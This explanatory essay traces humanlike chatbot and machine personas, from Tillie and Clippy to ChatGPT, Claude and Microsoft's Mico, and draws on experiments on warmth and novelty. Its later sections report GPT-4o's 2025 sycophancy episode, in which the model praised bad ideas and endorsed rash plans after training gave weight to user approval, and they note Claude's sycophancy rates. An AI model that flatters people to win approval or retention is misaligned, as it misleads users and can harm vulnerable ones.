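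In the main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to different versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two groups of features. The first was appearance and delivery, where the humanlike version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, slang and an uneven reply speed. The second was sociability, which included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Some people got both groups of features, some got one, and the rest got neither.

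People rated a friendly chatbot called Alex about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than a neutral one with a robot emoji, but there was no significant difference in how intelligent or competent they thought the two were. The first step of the expectation gap, in which a humanlike design makes a chatbot seem more able, therefore didn't happen.

Perhaps fluent language had already raised people's expectations as far as they would go. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to sense a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. If this is right, a company can't close the gap by removing a name and a photograph, because the model will still write like a capable person. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues couldn't test this, since even their least humanlike version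 wrote fluently.

Greater human-likeness didn't increase trust either. In a game with real incentives, people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they gave almost exactly the same number to the most and least humanlike versions. They sent more messages to the most humanlike version, but the effect was small, and that version's longer replies may have encouraged people to write more.

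This differs from what people say they want. After the first experiment, 76% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used. A company that relied on such a survey would probably expect too much from making its AI more humanlike.

Some of the evidence on trust is positive. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found in more than 2,000 conversations that warmth and "cognitive empathy" predicted both how far people trusted a model and how useful they found it. This may be compatible with the negative findings. Cognitive empathy means working out what somebody else is thinking, and a chatbot that does this well gives better answers. Adding emojis and follow-up questions makes a chatbot friendlier without making it better at understanding people.

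The effects also differed between countries, which the averages don't show. Brazilians who used the more humanlike versions were more inclined to use AI again, to trust it and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with the humanlike name and delivery but no extra warmth made people less inclined to do any of these. Only about 100 people used each version in each country, so these results need repeating.

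The Japanese result is surprising because people in Japan buy Lovots and have held funerals for Aibos. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines may notice more quickly when one seems fake. Another possibility is that robot pets can more easily avoid seeming fake. Lovot, for example, doesn't talk, so it can't say anything that sounds insincere.

### Warmth over 18 days and over four weeks

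A few minutes' chat about food can't show whether people will come back to a chatbot. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a commercial chatbot from Singapore, for 18 days in December 2025. The company randomly assigned about half of them to a chatbot with a warm, empathetic persona and the rest to one with a concise, neutral persona, using the same underlying model for both.

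Users with the warm persona sent 24% more messages, started 8% more sessions, and had the chatbot create 12% more files, such as images and slide decks. These figures come from people's use of a real product, which makes them better evidence than questionnaire answers.

The effect depended on what people came for. The researchers sorted users by their first message, which users wrote before the persona could influence them. In the first session, the warm persona made no significant difference to people who started with a task. With that persona, people who started with a social message exchanged 16% more messages but did not create more files. Those who came to learn about something also exchanged about 16% more messages, and they created 19% more files.

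This partly supports the earlier distinction between products for getting things done and products for company. The warm persona increased later sessions by 49% among people who had started socially, but it also increased them by about 12% among people who had started with a task.

The effect on return visits was small in absolute terms. Users averaged only 1.7 sessions each over the 18 days, so an 8% increase is roughly one extra session for every seven or eight people. More files don't prove that people got what they wanted, because somebody who dislikes the first picture may ask for another. Each extra message also uses the company's computing power, whether or not it produces anything.

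In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how using a warm chatbot almost every day affects people. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The model's five versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and tried hard to build a relationship. The researchers created these versions by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, so participants couldn't easily undo the effect by asking it to behave differently.

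After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by about 0.19. At those rates, the gap would have closed after another 11 or 12 sessions, but nobody tested whether it did.

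This is the clearest experimental evidence so far for Shneiderman's novelty effect, and it comes from a model that could hold a proper conversation. People also found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, at the start or at the end. But moderately warm versions were the most popular throughout. The warmest version put people off, which looks like an uncanny valley effect in manner.

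Li and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, because the warm persona's effect on the number of sessions grew during their experiment. This may be because a typical Agnes user had only one or two sessions. Kirk's participants also strongly preferred the warm versions at that stage, and got used to them only after many more conversations. The experiments also measured different things, since Agnes users could leave whenever they liked, while Kirk's participants had agreed to keep talking and could only lower their ratings.

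A company that tested only first conversations would overestimate the appeal of warmth nearly threefold. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers make a similar mistake when they train models on people's preferences in single conversations. Microsoft's early tests of Clippy had the same weakness.

People don't necessarily stop using a chatbot when they enjoy it less. Kirk's participants grew sadder over the weeks about conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions, even as they enjoyed those versions less. Those who had used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Return visits are therefore an unreliable sign that people like a persona, because they may come back out of attachment when they no longer enjoy it much.

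## Did competition remove the characters, or did something else?

Competition probably removed fewer characters than one might expect. In the four-week British experiment, warm chatbots had lost most of their advantage over cold ones by the twentieth conversation. If characters generally wear off like that, bored customers should switch to a rival that sells the same product without one, and the first company should drop its own character to win them back. But characters disappeared about as often where customers had no plain alternative as where they had one.

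The table covers the better-documented humanlike products that came before language-model chatbots, excluding robot animals. A touchscreen, a paper map or a person counts as a rival if it did the same job. The causes are judgements, and a few are little better than guesses.

| Product | Humanlike layers | Outcome | Most likely cause | Easy to choose a rival without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tillie | Name, face, song | Removed | Familiarity, perhaps a merger | No, only by changing banks |
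| Jeanie (cash machine) | Name, face | Reduced to a name | Familiarity | No, only by changing banks |
| Granny | Face, personality | Removed | Scolding and accent | No, only by changing banks |
| Citibank's screens | First-person text | Kept until at least 2003 | Cost customers no time | No, only by changing banks |
| Microsoft Bob | Cartoon guides | Removed | Price and awkward design | Yes, plain Windows |
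| Clippy | Name, face, personality | Reduced, then removed | Interruptions, then familiarity | No, but they could switch it off |
| Ask Jeeves | Name, cartoon butler | Removed | Unclear | Yes, other search sites |
| Car warnings | Voice | Removed | A chime was enough | Yes, most other cars |
| Car navigation | Voice | Kept | Drivers must watch the road | Yes, a paper map |
| Amtrak's Julie | Name, voice | Kept into the 2020s | Callers had no screen | No |
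| Siri | Name, voice, "I" | Kept | Useful when hands are busy | Yes, the touchscreen |
| Alexa | Name, voice, "I" | Kept | Useful when hands are busy | Yes, Google's speakers |
| Google Assistant | Voice, "I" | Moved to Gemini | Google had a newer product | Yes, the touchscreen |
| Cortana | Name, voice, backstory | Removed | Computers had keyboards | Yes, typing |
| Erica | Name, conversation | Kept | Quick answers and alerts | No, only by changing banks |
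| Nomi | Name, voice, moving face | Kept | Some buyers like it | Yes, the same car without the head |
| Jibo | Name, voice, moving body | Removed | Price, too little to do | Yes, smart speakers |
| Pepper | Name, voice, humanoid body | Removed | Unreliable, too little to do | Yes, human staff |

Users could easily choose a plain rival in eleven of these eighteen cases. The character or its face disappeared in six of those eleven (55%) and in four of the other seven (57%). Reclassifying one case would shift either percentage by about ten points, so these counts can't rule out a modest effect of competition, though a strong one ought to be visible.

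Whether the product had a face or body matters far more than competition. Of the nine products with a face or body, all but Nomi lost it. Of the nine without one, only the car warnings and Cortana disappeared. Including the phone assistant Wildfire would make that three of ten, and including the newsreader Ananova and IKEA's Anna would raise the losses among products with a face or body to ten of eleven. Age may explain part of the difference, because most of the faces date from before 2000 and have had longer to disappear.

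### Competition often worked the other way

Competition led companies to give many machines characters in the first place. Banks named their cash machines because an Atlanta bank had named its own Tillie, and Amazon and Google put cheap talking speakers in many homes partly to keep up with each other.

Companies that advertised the lack of a character, as Volkswagen did with its silent Jetta, were usually joining in a joke that was already popular. Microsoft's website making fun of Clippy received about 22 million page views, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35*. The traffic shows that many people enjoyed the joke, but not whether any of them upgraded to Office XP.

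Ask Jeeves faced the most direct competition, since users could switch in seconds to a search engine that had no butler. Google had no character and took most of the market, but it also gave better results, so the butler may not have contributed to Ask Jeeves's decline. Jibo lost to smart speakers that also had voices and, in Alexa's case, a human name. In both cases, customers left for something that worked better or cost less.

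### Dislike and bad manners

If users simply disliked characters, they would have objected to polite ones as well as rude ones, and hardly anyone would have missed them. But opinion of Clippy was more divided than its reputation suggests. In *Clippy and User Experience* (Kennedy, 2004), a Clippy fan thought he was one of about half a dozen, and was surprised to learn from Microsoft's Chris Pratley that users were split about 50–50. Pratley said this was "not good enough" when a significant part of the other half felt strongly negative. In the 2005 Microsoft post *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky said the company still got letters from people who loved "the little guy".

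A character can be popular with half its users and still be a bad feature to give everyone. This explains Clippy fairly well, but not Jeanie, whose face drew no recorded complaints, or why Alexa has lasted.

If the characters disappeared because they behaved badly, people should have complained about what they did, and better-behaved characters should have survived. People did complain about the behaviour of Granny, Chrysler's nagging cars and Clippy, which a former Bob developer commenting on Hardcore Software thought came across as smug. SIGCIS compares Clippy with the red line that word processors draw under misspelt words. The line is also unrequested help, but users can deal with it whenever they like. Because the line has no face, the comparison shows that good timing works, but not whether a well-timed character would.

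Sinofsky and Horvitz weren't the only people at Microsoft who disagreed about the cause. According to Pratley, many people in Office thought even an ideal version wouldn't have worked well enough, while others thought a little more work would have fixed it. The company never released the polite version that could have shown who was right.

### Price and usefulness

Some products, such as Bob, Jibo and Pepper, would probably have failed even without a character. If they failed because they weren't useful enough, useful products with a persona should have survived, and Alexa, Erica and spoken navigation did.

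Competition is the best explanation of why whole products disappeared, but it is much less helpful in explaining why characters disappeared when they were only features of a product. People kept using the cash machines after Tillie, their smiling girl character, had gone. Office sold in enormous numbers before, during and after Clippy. Something else must explain why companies took characters out of products that customers still wanted.

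### Mergers, and buyers who weren't users

If mergers removed the characters, the characters should have disappeared soon after takeovers and survived at companies that stayed independent. Tillie roughly fits this pattern, but Jeanie and Birmingham's William Teller don't. Mergers were also so common that almost any bank with a mascot would eventually have gone through one. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia, First Union, a North Carolina company, acquired the Georgia Railroad Bank in 1986, and First Union's Georgia bank later took over three more institutions. A merger around the time a mascot disappeared is therefore weak evidence that the merger was the cause.

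Shared brands are a more plausible influence, because they left less room for one bank's mascot. Lott (2021), in *Happy 50th Birthday, ATM*, describes helping to set up several statewide cash machine networks that grew into regional, national and international ones. But shared brands can't explain what happened outside banking.

There is less evidence that the gap between buyers and users removed the characters. If it did, characters should vanish from products that employers buy and last in products that people buy for themselves. The San Francisco bank whose information chief hated Clippy fits this pattern, but that is one anecdote. People bought Bob, Jibo and talking cars with their own money, and those disappeared too.

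### Edison's dim light bulb

The remaining explanation is that the characters were temporary aids that helped newcomers get used to a machine and then were no longer needed. Something similar happened with electric light. *When innovations meet institutions* (Hargadon and Douglas, 2001) examines how Thomas Edison persuaded people to replace well-established gas lighting. He made electricity resemble gas as closely as he could by generating it centrally, incorporating his business as a gas company, and charging by meter at enormous expense.

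One Useful Thing's *The 13 Watt Light Bulb and the Bulldozer on the Falcon* describes some drawbacks of imitating gas lighting. Edison limited his bulbs to 13 watts because a gas lamp gave about as much light as a 12-watt bulb. He buried his wires because gas came through underground pipes, but the wires had no insulation and often failed or leaked current. His team had so much trouble with the meters that customers got their first six months of electricity free. He also added lampshades, which electric bulbs didn't need. Edison made the bulbs dim deliberately, writing in his notebooks, quoted in MediaCat's *All that is solid*, that he wanted "a small light having the mildness of gas".

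Hargadon and Douglas call this *robust design*, in which some details of a new product make it familiar but leave room for the product and people's understanding of it to change. They contrast the electric light with two failures, Edison's phonograph and the online service Prodigy, which they think were too unfamiliar for people to know what to do with. In CapRadio's *Designing The Revolution*, Hargadon adds that design usually aims to make a product stand out from its competitors, but that a product with no real competitors often has to look like the thing it replaces.

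Tillie's portrait wasn't necessary for the cash machine to work, but it connected an unfamiliar steel box with the teller people knew. Edison's 13-watt limit served roughly the same purpose. According to Wells Fargo, employees demonstrated the early machines. The portrait and the demonstrators are both gone, but that alone doesn't show that customers rejected either.

This kind of aid doesn't need a character. A University of British Columbia lecture on software bloat describes a "training wheels" word processor that blocked some functions and common errors. Researchers twice compared twelve beginners using it with twelve others using the full version. On simple tasks, the beginners with the cut-down version were significantly faster and made significantly fewer errors. They would presumably have wanted the blocked functions eventually.

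If characters are temporary aids, they should appear when a machine is new, disappear quietly once people know how to use it, and return when the machine takes on unfamiliar jobs. The characters on cash machines followed this pattern. Clippy fits less well because many people hated it from the start, and the names Siri and Alexa have lasted far longer than people need to learn to use the assistants. These exceptions may arise because a familiar feature can outlast its first purpose if people find another reason to keep it. For example, bulbs soon became much brighter than gas lamps, but people still buy lampshades because they soften the glare and look nice.

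### When does a character stop paying for itself?

Suppose a cash machine shows a friendly character that takes up 5 cents' worth of the customer's time on every visit. The character also reassures the customer, but less each time, so that after *n* earlier uses the reassurance is worth 30 × 0.7^*n* cents.

| Use | Reassurance (cents) | After subtracting 5 cents of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0 | +25.0 |
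| 2nd | 21.0 | +16.0 |
| 3rd | 14.7 | +9.7 |
| 4th | 10.3 | +5.3 |
| 5th | 7.2 | +2.2 |
| 6th | 5.04 | +0.04 |
| 7th | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 20th | 0.03 | −4.97 |

The character makes money on the first six uses and loses money from the seventh on. The early gains total 58 cents, and the losses cancel them by the twentieth use. The character itself does not change, and a survey on day one would have shown that customers liked it.

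If customers also get 8 cents of enjoyment from the character on every visit, and this never fades, they are always better off with it, by 3 cents even after the reassurance has gone. Much of the disagreement about humanlike design depends on whether that lasting enjoyment exists and whether it's worth more than the time the character takes.

The bank's best choice also depends on how much of the use comes from first-timers. Suppose the bank must show the character to everybody or nobody, and customers get no lasting enjoyment from it. Of 1,000 uses, 300 are by first-timers, who gain 25 cents each, and 700 are by experienced customers, who lose about 5 cents each time. Customers gain $75 and lose $35, so the bank should keep the character. If first-timers make only 50 of the 1,000 uses, customers gain $12.50 and lose $47.50, so the bank should drop it. The break-even point is about one use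 in six. If a bank installs its first machines and then gains few new customers, the first-timers' share will fall below that point, and the bank should drop the character even if nobody complains and no rival does anything.

Newcomers account for a smaller share of a program's use than they might seem to, because they soon gain experience. According to SIGCIS, the share of American households with a computer rose from 23% to 37% between 1993 and 1997, so at least 14 of every 37 computer-owning households in 1997 were fairly new to it. That made a friendly guide seem sensible. But someone who opens Word every working day gets through their first six uses in little more than a week, and after that Clippy was mostly appearing to people who no longer needed it.

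One solution is to show the character only to people who need it. A cash machine could do this fairly easily, since it reads the customer's card. But in 2001 eWeek's *A Tale of Two User Groups* called helping novices without bothering most other users "an extremely difficult task". An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because the seller in effect chooses for nearly everyone by setting the default. A column that Microsoft (2011) published pointed out that few users ever change a default, and that all the fuss about Clippy's removal concerned the default setting of one checkbox.

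The example also suggests why rivals without characters made so little difference. An experienced customer who uses the machine 100 times a year loses about $5 worth of time to the character, and hardly anybody would change banks or learn a different word processor for that. Competition can remove an irritating character when switching takes almost no time or money, but most of these characters came with a product or service that people had much stronger reasons to keep.

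### How much can eighteen cases show?

People remember the famous failures. Clippy still has memes, while hardly anyone jokes about Amtrak's Julie, so a list compiled from memory will contain too many failures. Adding Julie and Citibank's screens to the table helps, but other quiet successes have probably left no record.

New products of every kind also disappear, so the number of failures means little without a comparison. Studies since 1977 have put the failure rate for new products at 40% or less, according to *New Product Failure Rates*, which calls the common claim of 80% or more a myth. The rate also depends on how long products are followed. Victory, Nenycz-Thiel and colleagues (2021), in *How common is new product failure and when does it vary?*, followed 83,719 new packaged goods in the United States, counting each version separately. A quarter were no longer bought after one year,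 and about 40% after two.

On those figures, a fifth of the products that survived the first year disappeared in the second (15 out of 75). If a fifth of the survivors disappeared every year after that, only about 10% would be left after ten years. That estimate is too low, since products that have lasted a few years are probably less likely to disappear than new ones. Still, ten of the eighteen humanlike features disappeared, over periods ranging from a year to several decades, and the groceries studied by Victory and colleagues may have done no better. A fair test would compare humanlike products with plain ones launched in the same year at similar prices, and the record contains almost no such pairs.

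The definition of "humanlike" can also change the result. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, Lieberman (2009) describes the problem of "disappearing AI", in which people stop counting AI as AI once it works, so the field gets no credit. He notes that most people think of a Roomba as a household appliance more than a robot. Similarly, few drivers would now call spoken directions a humanlike interface. The failure rate is eight out of nine if only faces and bodies count, but ten out of eighteen if every voice and every "I" counts. A sceptic could accurately cite the first figure and a supporter the second.

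### Lieberman's reply

Lieberman wrote partly to answer people who treated Clippy-like failures as proof that AI didn't belong in interfaces. The first commercial window systems, such as the Xerox Star and early versions of Windows, weren't well accepted either. Their developers didn't conclude that windows were a bad idea, and the Macintosh and Windows 3.0 eventually succeeded. He thought animated agents might also make a comeback if they were "more polite, less intrusive, and better thought out".

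Some of the early criticism of windows sounds like the criticism of characters, but it was a very poor guide to whether the idea would succeed. Sinofsky's Microsoft post collects examples, including a 1984 report in *Byte* that some users saw the mouse, windows and desktop as "silly, useless frills". In 1983 *Computerworld* wrote that the mouse had "the aura of a gimmick".

Lieberman's comparison with on-screen windows is a good reason not to treat Clippy's failure as final, but a weaker reason to expect a comeback. He chose an idea that succeeded, just as Shneiderman chose products that failed, and many unpopular inventions have stayed unpopular. Windows also became more useful as people learned to use them, whereas a character's reassurance is most useful when people first start.

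Lieberman argued that AI interfaces may do badly in short tests because they need time to learn about their users, so longer studies are fairer to them. That may well be true of the help they give, but Clippy's face had the opposite problem, since testers often liked it at first. Seventeen years after his article, he has been right about speech and natural language, which people now use every day, but animated faces have made much less of a comeback.

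## What have AI companies done with the personalities of their assistants?

Clippy was a separate piece of software, so Microsoft could remove it without changing how Word worked. Other people could also reuse the character. In 2025 the engineer Felix Rieseberg made it the interface for a language model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

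A language model learns its manner along with its language, from an enormous amount of human writing. In that writing people say "I", apologise, joke and cheer each other up, and the model can do the same without anyone adding a character. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Automatons* that only people used language until recently, so a system trained on human text can easily seem human even if nobody intended it. Freire and colleagues note that, for Descartes, the only reliable outward sign of thought was the apt use of words in endlessly varied situations. Until recently, machines generally couldn't converse well enough to test that idea.

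An AI company that wants a plain assistant has to train or instruct the model to be plain, whereas a 1970s bank had to add something to a cash machine to make it friendly.

### How a company sets a persona

After its first round of training, a model has no settled character. It continues whatever text it gets, so it may write like a priest or a sales assistant depending on how the text begins. The company then trains it to behave like one consistent assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model first learns from ideal answers written by people or other AI systems. It then writes its own replies, which OpenAI scores, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each score combines several measures, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

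OpenAI also has written guidelines for behaviour, called the Model Spec. It can put instructions in front of every conversation, in a *system prompt* that users don't normally see, and users can add their own instructions. Instructions are much quicker to change than training.

Companies also choose how their assistants greet users. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2025) compares the greeting of Google's chatbot Bard, "I'm Bard, your creative and helpful collaborator", with ChatGPT's, "What can I help with?" ChatGPT's greeting is nearly the same as the one on Citibank's cash machines in 1989.

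### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users complained almost immediately that the new version praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user asked ChatGPT, as a joke, about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which includes endorsing people's doubts, anger and rash plans as well as flattering them.

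OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. To see how that can happen, suppose the model could give either of two replies to the question about the café, and each is scored out of ten for quality and for how much users like it.

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Total if quality counts for 80% | Total if quality counts for 40% |
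|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

With these marks, the flattering reply scores higher whenever quality counts for less than half of the total, so a model can end up flattering people without anyone deciding that it should.

Before the release, OpenAI tried several candidate versions on small groups of users. The users preferred the flattering version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that this version felt off. OpenAI followed the test results and released it, and has since said that this "was the wrong call".

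*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that A/B testing is a kind of training. If a company keeps only the changes that bring people back, it will end up with a model that is good at bringing people back, even if it never intended to build one. The logic is sound, but the selection pressure is far weaker than in real training, because OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, while training adjusts a model a huge number of times.

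OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on the Monday. The persona had done well in testing, but it lasted about four days. Clippy had also done well in tests, though its users took longer to turn against it. But the complaints about GPT-4o came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and it isn't clear how many of the other 500 million minded the flattery.

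OpenAI couldn't remove the flattery as easily as Microsoft had removed the paperclip. The March version it restored was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less admitted. But that version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those improvements, so hundreds of millions of people went on using a flattering model.

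The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. No earlier character in this history had exposed its maker to anything comparable. Cases collected by reporters can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

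### GPT-4o goes, comes back and goes again

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by then. Many who protested called the new model cold. One compared it to an "overworked secretary" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*), and another wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning". A furious Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* got 10,000 upvotes.

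Altman gave in the next day, 8 August, and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

Nobody had protested like this when Microsoft switched Clippy off. But users complained about more than GPT-5's coldness. It chose automatically between several models, which Willison thought made its answers less predictable for experienced users. Others had developed ways of working with GPT-4o, particularly for fiction and role-play, and suddenly lost them. Some of the anger would probably have followed any sudden change, even to a warmer model.

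OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025. If the 0.1% referred to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly by late 2025, the figure would be 800,000.

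The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Those customers also had to pick GPT-4o from a menu, and most people never change a default. Still, anyone who felt they had lost a friend would surely have found the menu. The protesters were a small share of ChatGPT's users, but they cared a great deal.

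They weren't worth much money to OpenAI either. The Plus plan costs $20 a month, according to VentureBeat, so 100,000 subscribers bring in $24 million a year and 800,000 bring in $192 million. Investors valued the company at around $500 billion. Most of these people probably didn't cancel. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some had cancelled the previous August, but ChatGPT still grew from 700 million weekly users to 800 million that autumn.

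OpenAI's managers were concerned despite those figures. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Perhaps ChatGPT would have grown faster with a warmer model. Turley also said the company faced its greatest competition ever, so in this case competition was a reason to add personality.

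Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after its shutdown in February. Before the shutdown, thousands of messages about the model appeared in the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest. Some users began building their own copies through OpenAI's paid service for programmers, where the model was still available. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

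### Warmth becomes a setting

After the flattery episode, OpenAI concluded that "a single default can’t capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. By late 2025 users could make ChatGPT "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and they later got separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Amazon takes the same approach with its four styles for Alexa. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI *removed* GPT-4o but kept some of its warmth as an option in other models.

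The default personality still matters most because nearly everyone gets it. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI changed the default to use more of what ChatGPT knows about each user and fewer gratuitous emoji. Emoji are decoration that people soon tire of, but an assistant that remembers a user's allergies is more useful and also a little more like a friend.

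A setting can't guarantee that a persona will last. OpenAI said complaints about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1, a warmer model released in November 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, after about four months, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Jeanie's painted face lasted for many years because a bank had no reason to replace a working cash machine. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and the assistant's manner changes a little each time, even if its name stays the same.

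### What the companies say they are aiming for

Anthropic has made the most explicit case for giving an assistant a character. *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that the company trained Claude to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic argued that a model always has some sort of manner, and that its character affects how it handles situations its makers didn't foresee. A model could agree with whoever it was talking to, always take the middle position, or claim to have no leanings. Anthropic thought that agreeing with everyone was pandering, and that claiming to have no leanings was misleading because training gives a model leanings. It also wrote that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait.

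This is a better argument than the ones Microsoft had for the paperclip, because a language model can't go without a manner. But it only justifies giving the model some considered character, not making that character warm or giving it a human name. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if people like it. And good intentions don't eliminate flattery. In May 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that Claude had been sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which the company described as exceptions. People may badly want agreement in those conversations.

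OpenAI's position is similar in principle. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that ChatGPT should be warm without trying to form emotional bonds with people. Altman said in August that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with it. One percent of its 700 million users would be 7 million people. The company later estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI also tracks how often people return, which its spokeswoman said shows whether ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but the flattering version had also brought people back.

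Mustafa Suleyman, then in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, gave the strongest warning in an August 2025 essay. He argued that companies would soon be able to build AI that seemed conscious with existing methods. He didn't claim that it would be conscious, but he worried that many people would believe it was, form attachments to it and campaign for its rights. He wanted companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person", and to avoid designs in which it claims to have feelings or experiences.

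Suleyman did not object to personality itself, and two months later Microsoft gave its chatbot, Copilot, a face. The two positions are compatible in theory. Freire and colleagues describe research in which people judge separately whether something can plan and act and whether it can feel, so a company could make an assistant friendly and capable while discouraging the belief that it feels anything. This is difficult in practice because emotionally expressive language helps give people the impression of a feeling mind, and a face that reacts to what they say can only strengthen that impression.

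### Meta's celebrities and Microsoft's blob

The Copilot face was an added part, like the humanlike features of older interfaces. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already tried something similar. In September 2023 it announced 28 AI characters, several of which had celebrities' faces but different names. Snoop Dogg appeared as a "Dungeon Master" and Kendall Jenner as "Billie". Meta reportedly paid one star as much as $5 million. It dropped the celebrity characters less than a year later, in the summer of 2024, and offered people tools to make their own characters.

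Some invented characters lasted a little longer. Olteanu and colleagues mention "Liv", who claimed to be a "proud Black queer momma of 2", and "Grandpa Brian", whose made-up biography supposedly combined the lives of real African American elders. Meta deleted these accounts in January 2025 after people noticed them and objected.

Meta's characters can't have failed for lack of potential users, because Meta has billions. People with questions could ask Meta's plain assistant, and fans of Snoop Dogg presumably wanted Snoop Dogg himself. Meta could also drop the characters easily, since the language model was just as useful without a celebrity's face.

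In October 2025, Microsoft launched Mico, an optional floating blob with a face that changed colour and expression as people talked to Copilot aloud. Microsoft (2025) called it "expressive, customizable, and warm". According to GeekWire, Mico reflected Suleyman's bet that warmth and personality would win users away from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) calls the bet "not stupid", because if all assistants answer about equally well, people may choose the one that is nicest to use.

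The Next Web cites an estimate of 38.5 million monthly users for Microsoft's consumer Copilot app, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT. In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of Copilot, and in July he told his staff to focus on "real work". In August Microsoft began removing Mico, Copilot's animated character, from voice conversations. The Next Web gives the date as 18 August, but Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that the change would reach accounts in waves, with no single date.

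Mico's failure is weaker evidence against personality than it looks. The 38.5 million figure counts the app's users, and it isn't clear how many of them ever turned Mico on. Microsoft was also merging its consumer and business apps and dropping several other features, such as group chats. ChatGPT, which was far ahead of Copilot, also let users choose a personality. Mico does show that an optional face wasn't enough to make a little-used assistant popular.

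Microsoft has kept the voice but moved the face to Learn Live, a tutoring feature, where the company says the character has "the most room to grow". The Next Web reads this as a polite admission of failure. It may be, but tutoring also suits a character that reassures beginners. Experienced users of a cash machine don't need encouragement, but pupils become beginners again each time they start a new topic, such as algebra after fractions.

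### Do business customers ask for less personality?

Microsoft has had more success selling Copilot for work. The business version had 30 million paid seats in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Employers buy those seats largely for help inside Word, Excel and Outlook, so the figure is weak evidence of what staff think of Copilot's personality.

Microsoft has even removed the Copilot name from some of its programs. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) reports that Notepad no longer has the Copilot logo, and that Microsoft kept the AI features behind it but now calls them "Writing Tools". Microsoft made the change after complaints about too much AI in Windows, so users may have been objecting to the AI more than to its personality.

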